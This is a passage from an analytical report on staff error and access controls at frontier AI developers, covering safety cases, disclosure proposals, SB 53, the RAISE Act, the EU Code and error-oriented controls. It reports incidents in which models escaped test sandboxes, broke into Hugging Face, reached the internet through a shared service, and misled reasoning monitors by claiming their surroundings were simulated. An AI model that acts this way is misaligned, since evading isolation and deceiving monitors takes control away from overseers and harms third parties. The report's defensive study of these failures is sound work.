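- Limit the claim to a setting with specified oversight, and treat the safety case as inapplicable wherever that oversight is missing.
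- Test the whole agent, including its tools, instead of mainly testing the model.

They also want developers in general to define severe harm, state who will use a model, and analyse how human error or excessive permissions could lead to harm. DeepMind had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

In DeepMind's defence, the safety case was mainly about scheming, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had supported a real deployment decision or was a research exercise. They also describe it as unusually explicit about its weak points. Its omission of staff error would matter much less if its main claim were narrower.

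### Proposals for reports on internal use

Two proposals from 2026 would give regulators more information about internal models. Neither treats staff error as a risk in its own right.

Delaney and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a guide for companies that must report on internal use. It covers two threats: AI systems that misbehave on their own initiative and insiders who go "rogue". The guide recommends assessing means, motive and opportunity for each threat, and presents harm as the result of all three together.

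That works for sabotage but not for accidents. An engineer with a powerful agent and broad permissions has the means and opportunity to wreck a training cluster, but no motive. Under the guide's scheme, good evidence about her character would lower the estimated risk, even though it has no bearing on whether she'll type the wrong file path. The guide warns that even the best vetting can't remove the risk from insiders, so it doesn't endorse the trusted-insider argument, but its model of insider harm doesn't include errors. The guide also explicitly excludes capability failures, such as a model writing incorrect code because a task is too hard for it.

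Some of the information the guide requests would reveal errors anyway. Companies should report security violations "whether or not malicious intent was established", the number of people who can use models with reduced safeguards, and any security breaches. A regulator could learn a lot about negligence from this information, although the guide lists the violations under motive.

The guide's triggers for a new safety case are a bigger problem. Under the guide, a serious unforeseen incident should prompt one, but adding a single tool, fixing a bug in a tool or updating a system prompt normally should not. Companies can't write a new safety case for every small change, but errors often enter through such changes, as with the update that revived Grok's old instructions.

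The guide recommends that companies compare the risk of internal use with the risk of AI systems that are already public. This comparison makes sense for misuse, because an employee gains little from an internal model that is no better at designing weapons than a public one. It is less useful for errors, because an internal agent may be no more capable than its public version but still be able to delete training data that no customer's agent can reach. The comparison therefore has to include permissions, and the guide does count expanded access as a source of added risk.

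The other proposal, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), lists 15 questions for developers, including who has access to internal models, which uses are prohibited and how staff can report incidents. None of them covers how often staff make consequential errors. Its examples of incidents that developers should disclose are actions by models, such as a model trying to copy itself out of the company.

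One of their four priority questions would help with errors, though: what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? The answer would indicate whether anyone was likely to catch a reversed reward or a grader that could see the model's reasoning. They also note that information about a model's autonomy and human oversight can indicate how severe "internal accidents" might be.

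### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report on that risk to the state about every three months. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to describe how they use a model, including for developing or overseeing other models.

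| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk without any reference to ill will. It is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

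- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An employee's mistake could lead to any of these three. If a model broke out of a misconfigured hacking test and did $1 billion of damage, the incident would probably qualify. But if a coding agent misread an instruction and wiped out a company's computing cluster, the incident probably would not qualify, however high the cost, because the agent would have done none of the three.

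SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also does not depend on intent, but leaves out most near misses. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They must report unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, only if either causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

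If an engineer accidentally made a frontier model's weights public and someone copied them, the rule on weights would require the developer to report the copying only if somebody was hurt. The leaked xAI keys and the exposed Claude Code source would not be reportable either. The deception rule might apply to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but only if exploiting software flaws counts as deceiving the developer.

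New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE in June 2025 that covered errors better. Its list of safety incidents included the "inadvertent release" of model weights, if the release demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. The final act follows California's text much more closely.

The EU rules have a lower threshold. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident can qualify even if nobody intended it. The Code also gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which could include break-ins like those during Anthropic's tests.

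The EU rules are less certain to cover a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act can apply when a developer uses a system for its own purposes, but the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Detailed reports on a model are due when the developer puts it on the market. A model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, might therefore get less scrutiny than a weaker public one. The American laws explicitly cover internal use. They require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.

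Enforcement depends heavily on what the companies write in their plans. Delaney and colleagues point out that the American laws require developers to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for them. Kwon and Casper add that neither law provides for independent verification. Developers can also change their plans. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Those commitments were not about staff error, but a company could also remove a promise about internal permissions and would then have no legal duty to keep it.

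### How well the developers' defence holds up

A developer could reply that the law is right to focus on catastrophes, because a company can manage ordinary errors itself. It has few internal users, logs what they do, and can correct faults quickly. The developer could add that its researchers need unrestricted models to make AI safer.

Having few users reduces the number of errors. In the earlier example, 2,000 staff made 250 consequential errors a year, and at the same rate 50 staff would make about six. But the people who keep access are likely to be those with the widest permissions, so the largest possible error may be as bad as before. The number of users can also be larger than the company intends, as it was when Anthropic's filters were off for about 50,000 contractors. Charnock and colleagues' question about who has access is useful because a developer would have to check the number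 of users to answer it.

Internal use has the advantage of fast correction, because a developer can switch off an internal agent without negotiating with customers. However, the developer has to notice the problem first. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Some errors also do damage too quickly for a person to respond. For example, Knight Capital's software sent an average of about 1,500 orders a second. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no information on how quickly anyone could intervene or who had the authority to do so.

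Logging helps with detection only if a person or program examines the logs in time. A company that deleted its logs after the 30 days mentioned in the survey would have no record of a break-in that it discovered seven months later. Practice has improved since the survey. Anthropic now monitors most of its internal use of agents, and Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But Charnock and colleagues also report that David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

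The developers' best point is that they need unrestricted models for safety testing. A company can't measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon if the model refuses to answer, so banning unrestricted versions would leave everyone knowing less about the danger. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in such a trial, on virology protocols.

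But this need only justifies letting a researcher work, for the length of a study, with a model that answers every question. It doesn't justify giving that model unnecessary internet access, as happened by mistake in Anthropic's hacking tests, or letting an engineer use it for routine coding.

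## What do access controls designed for error look like?

Access controls designed for error block mistaken actions, limit their effects or make them easy to reverse. They are based on the assumption that competent, well-meaning people will sometimes do the wrong thing. Controls designed for malice are meant to keep dangerous people out or catch them in the act.

| Control | Mainly stops | Effect on a malicious insider | Effect on an honest error |
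|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Malice | Keep out some people with a motive or a record | Almost none |
| Surveillance of staff | Malice | Deters some theft and reveals some | Finds some errors, but may discourage people from reporting their own |
| Compartments (staff see only their own project) | Malice | Limit what one person can steal | Limit the damage, but hide the error from colleagues |
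| Private defaults | Error | Little, because the insider can change the setting | A forgotten step leaves the file closed |
| Forcing functions (steps nobody can skip) | Error | Little, because the insider completes the step | Work stops until the check succeeds |
| Dry runs | Error | None, and they may help the insider plan | Show what a command would do before it runs |
| Undo | Error | Some, unless the insider can also delete the copies | Turns a loss into a delay |
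| Staged rollout | Error | Some, if a colleague watches the first stage | A fault reaches a few machines before it reaches all of them |
| Least privilege (only the permissions a task needs) | Both | Leaves less to abuse | The wrong command fails |
| Short-lived credentials | Both | A stolen key soon stops working | So does a leaked key or a forgotten permission |
| Network isolation | Both | Makes it harder to send data out | Contains a faulty script or a straying model |
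| Logging | Both | Gives investigators evidence | Shows what went wrong, often after the damage |

The controls in the last four rows don't depend on anyone's intentions, so a company can adopt them without first deciding whether error or malice is the larger threat, but it still has to decide where to apply them. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The company later admitted that this effort had missed its evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. People who ask what a thief would want are likely to overlook a test range full of fictional companies, because it contains nothing worth stealing. They are more likely to notice it if they ask where one wrong setting could do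 the most harm, because the models there have instructions to hack and few safeguards.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants an agent that runs on an unreleased model to find out why a production service is slow. The quickest way is to let the agent use her own account. A system designed for error would work differently:

1. The agent gets its own account, which starts with no permissions. If she forgets to add one, the agent stops and she notices. If it had started with all of hers and she had forgotten to remove one, she would have noticed nothing.
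2. She asks for permission to read the service's logs for the past week, until 6 p.m. The form has no option for "same access as me".
3. She picks a model. The list shows only versions with their safeguards on, unless she belongs to an approved study that needs another version, so she can't choose the wrong one because two names look alike.
4. A program tests the permissions from inside the agent's environment. It tries to load a public website, delete a dummy file and open a folder that the agent shouldn't see. The agent can't start unless all three attempts fail. This forcing function tests how the system is set up, whatever the engineer believes about it.
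5. A colleague reads her description of the task, but not her list of permissions, and writes down what the agent should need. The system shows them both any differences.
6. The agent finds a faulty setting and proposes a correction, which it has no permission to make. The engineer requests permission to change that one setting, and a dry run lists every machine the change would affect. If she expected three machines and sees 3,000, she has found her error before it did any harm.
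7. The change goes to one machine, then to 1% of them, then to the rest. If faults increase at any stage, the system restores the old setting.
8. Deletions take effect after 48 hours, and the backups belong to an account that neither she nor the agent can use.
9. At 6 p.m. the permissions expire, whether or not she remembers them.

Undoing an action doesn't help if the agent has posted customers' messages from the logs on a public website. The narrow read permission and the network test matter most for that kind of error, because they apply before any data leaks.

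The procedure also has to be quick. The engineer will probably follow steps 1 to 5 if they take ten minutes, but if they take two days, she may well use her own account and lose every protection on the list.

### Why a second check is worth less than it seems

Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad change in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But reviewers' errors are often related. They may have learned from the same outdated manual, or the second may relax because she knows a colleague has already looked.

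THERP, Swain and Guttmann's method for estimating human error, has a formula for each of several degrees of dependence. In these formulas, P is the chance that the second reviewer would miss a problem if she worked alone.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first one missed | With P = 0.01 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
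| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under moderate dependence, two reviewers are therefore about 15 times less effective than simple multiplication suggests. Hiring a better second reviewer barely helps, because (1 + 6P)/7 cannot fall below one seventh. Even if she would miss only one problem in 1,000 on her own, the pair would still miss about one in 700. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low, with the original reviewer, would improve the result to one in 1,700. Step 5 above is meant to reduce dependence by having the colleague write her own list before she sees the engineer's.

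The formulas are conventions, and analysts choose the degree of dependence by judgement. The formulas don't come from data on software reviews, so the figure of one in 660 is an illustration rather than a measurement.

Safeguards that involve no people are also open to common-cause failure. For example, two alarms that read the same log will both stay silent if the log stops recording. If two automatic checks each miss one error in 100, and a tenth of those misses come from a shared cause while the rest are independent, both checks will miss about one error in 925 (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009²). The shared cause accounts for 93% of these joint failures, so finding and removing it would prevent far more of them than improving either check.

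Anthropic found a weakness of this kind when it tested new monitors on its hacking incidents. Anthropic reports that these monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package because the monitor accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably in its tests. A monitor that checked only network addresses would not have read the misleading reasoning.

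OpenAI's test environment also had a shared weakness. Its test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the models used this service both to exchange messages and to reach the internet, so a single component undermined two kinds of isolation. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network control for high-risk work, one around the sandbox (the isolated machine on which the model acts) and one around the whole computing cluster.

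### What researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest for checks that a machine makes just before an action takes effect. Poon and colleagues (2010) observed about 14,000 doses of medicine at a Boston hospital that was introducing barcode scanners. Nurses with scanners had to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine, and got a warning if the two didn't match. Errors unrelated to timing occurred in 11.5% of doses on wards without scanners and 6.8% on wards with them. The researchers didn't assign wards at random, so other differences may explain some of the gap, but a real effect is plausible because the scanner warns nurses of a mismatch before they give the medicine.

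The nearest equivalent for leaked keys is GitHub's push protection, which rejects an upload if it contains a string in the format of a known key. GitHub said in 2023 that the feature had prevented about 17,000 leaks since its trial began in 2022, but this figure has no comparison group. GitHub made the feature the default for public uploads in 2024, yet the number of leaked secrets that GitGuardian found there rose in 2025. Push protection can't recognise ordinary passwords, and users can override it. It probably stops many of the leaks it is designed for, but a company that relied on it alone would still leak secrets.

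Results for checklists are mixed. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where authorities had told hospitals to adopt one. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

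Both studies compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so neither is conclusive. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had help training their teams. In Ontario, staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, as the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested at the time. If so, an AI developer that simply orders its teams to complete a checklist should expect results closer to Ontario's.

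Double checks have weaker support. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of nurses who check each other's medicines and found too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital and found that independent checks were rare. When the rules required a double check, the second nurse nearly always knew what the first had concluded, which is the kind of dependence that THERP's formulas describe.

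Pilots are also less reliable checkers than their reputation suggests. Dismukes and Berman (2010), who worked on human factors for NASA, observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, many of them in the checklists and cross-checks meant to catch other errors. Airliners have many other defences, and none of these flights ended in an accident.

Security training has produced disappointing results. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. People who received training after falling for a message had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than people who received none. Staff who had recently taken their compulsory annual course did no better than others. In an earlier study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, Lain and colleagues (2022) found that training people after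 they fell for a message even made them slightly more likely to fall for later ones.

Phishing involves an outsider who sets out to deceive, so these results apply more to compromised insiders than to errors people make on their own. Training may work better against mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent slips and lapses.

### When one control undermines another

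A company learns about many errors only because somebody admits to them. In a study of eight hospital units, Edmondson (1996) found that the better-led units had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safe enough to report mistakes. A company that punishes people for the incidents it records can therefore make its figures look better while learning less about its errors.

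Surveillance can have a similar effect. Thiel and colleagues (2021) gave people an opportunity to cheat on a task, and those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers suggest that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The experiment was online and had small stakes, so it is modest evidence about engineers at an AI company. Still, an engineer who thinks the security team keeps a file on her has an obvious reason to fix a mistake without reporting it.

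A developer can use the same log to prevent errors or to discipline the people who make them. If managers search it for people to discipline, staff will do risky work where it isn't logged. The developer could give only a small safety team access to the log, and require evidence of intent or concealment before anyone opens a disciplinary case.

Compartments conflict with error control more directly. They limit how much one mistake can expose, but they also reduce the number of people who might notice it. If only four engineers may see a project's settings, a colleague outside the group who would have recognised a dangerous one can't see it. One compromise is to keep a project's contents secret but publish its settings inside the company. Everyone there could then see that a server accepts outside connections, but only the project's members could see what is on it.

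Friction is the other common problem. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied barcode scanners at five hospitals and identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or carts so they could scan without walking to the bed. They had understandable reasons, such as wristbands that wouldn't scan and batteries that ran out. Users who switch off a coding agent's approval prompts are responding to a similar nuisance. A company should treat a popular workaround as evidence of a fault in the control, and measure how often a check blocks legitimate actions.

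### Blameless review and its critics

In a blameless review, investigators ask why an action made sense to the person who took it, and what would stop the next person from doing the same. They promise not to punish honest mistakes in return for a truthful account. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and it has since become common at software companies. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" when it disclosed its hacking incidents in July 2026. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the tests.

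Protecting people from punishment can greatly increase how often they report errors. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own errors confidentially and without penalty. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from 15 a year to about 980. This doesn't prove that flying became safer, but people can only correct errors they know about. In 2014, the CERT Insider Threat Team recommended a similar approach for computer security, in which organisations would report their own near misses to a confidential database. It took the idea from hospitals and factories, many of which already track near misses.

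Some critics argue that blamelessness can excuse people who don't try. Wachter and Pronovost (2009), two leaders of the patient safety movement, noted that many doctors still failed to wash their hands after years of education and better equipment. They proposed that once a hospital had made the rule easy to follow, doctors who kept ignoring it should face penalties, such as a week's suspension from treating patients. Other critics argue that people blame each other by reflex, and that a company which pretends otherwise only drives the blame into private conversations. People harmed by an error may also think the company is forgiving itself for harm done to them. That complaint is fair if the company uses the word "blameless" to avoid compensating them, but the review only needs to protect the employee who talks to investigators.

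An AI developer could copy the rule that US aviation authorities use to decide which violations to penalize. A pilot who reports a violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't apply if the violation was deliberate or criminal, if it led to an accident, or if the authorities have found the pilot in violation within the previous five years. The exception for accidents is the hardest to justify, since whether a mistake causes one often depends on luck.

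For harder cases, James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which the reviewer considers whether a similarly qualified colleague in the same situation might have done the same. An engineer who pastes a token into a shared document because the approved method takes a day would probably pass. Someone who reads a warning that their key is public, understands it and leaves the key active for two months would probably fail. So would someone who deletes a log to hide a mistake, or a manager who hears repeated complaints about an unworkable rule and does nothing.

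The test fails when a whole group has drifted away from a procedure. At Minot, many airmen might have skipped looking inside the missile, so the test would excuse each of them. Punishing one person for a habit that supervisors tolerated would be unfair and would teach the others to keep quiet. It makes more sense to announce that the habit must end, remove whatever made it convenient, and penalise people who knowingly continue. Negligence can therefore justify a sanction even when, by luck, it did no harm.

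### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

Both companies announced long lists of changes after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Many concern the models, such as training them to stop when a task turns out to be impossible. Others more directly address errors by staff or partners.

| Company | Change | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirm that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation | Somebody leaves a connection open |
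| Anthropic | Tell the model "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access" | The person who writes the prompt is wrong about the network |
| Anthropic | Confirm that each exercise has a solution | Somebody sets an impossible task |
| OpenAI | Pause the activity unless responders can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | A responder misjudges a warning |
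| OpenAI | Use its own models to keep testing whether the isolation works | Several harmless-looking changes combine to open a gap |

Anthropic's new wording for prompts is an easy and clever precaution. If somebody misconfigures the network, a statement that the model has no internet access becomes false, and the model may treat real websites as simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still applies, but the model may not obey it, so it is no substitute for checking the connection.

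Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the on-call staff who let the run continue in June would now need a reason to do so. The rule could fail if false alarms become so common that responders dismiss alerts out of habit. Anthropic had that problem with its training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

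One case offers some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works on a new error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The company reported the case itself, and the isolation had failed again, but the monitoring apparently caught the failure while the training run was still in progress.

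Tests on old incidents are weaker evidence, because the developers already know what they are looking for. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity, its expanded system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that, in a similar test, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case it disclosed in October. US Rep. Casar's office criticized Anthropic's earlier system in a letter to the company, writing that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have detected the July incidents.

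OpenAI's layers of monitoring may also share weaknesses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that light classifiers screen most activity first, an AI reviewer then examines what they flag, and an investigating agent looks into the most suspicious cases. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers clear, which is a good way to discover what they miss. But the reviewer and the investigator are both AI models that read the same transcripts, so reasoning that misleads one might mislead the other.

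Anthropic and OpenAI have extended their controls to more internal uses of their models since the summer. Anthropic applied its limits on live internet access to internal evaluations other than hacking tests, and moved some of those evaluations offline. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The wider coverage matters for staff error because an engineer's everyday coding agent can do as much damage as a model under test.

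Some of the protection still depends on people's diligence. Anthropic has asked every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the new practices, but a commitment doesn't block a test when someone forgets to follow those practices. It would be safer if Anthropic's servers refused requests from any test environment that hadn't passed an automatic check that day. Anthropic is building controls for its own staff that have a similar purpose.

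The changes also focus on tests and agents, where the summer's incidents happened, so they would do less about the other errors that staff at AI developers have made. An engineer can still upload a key to a public website from a laptop outside any sandbox.
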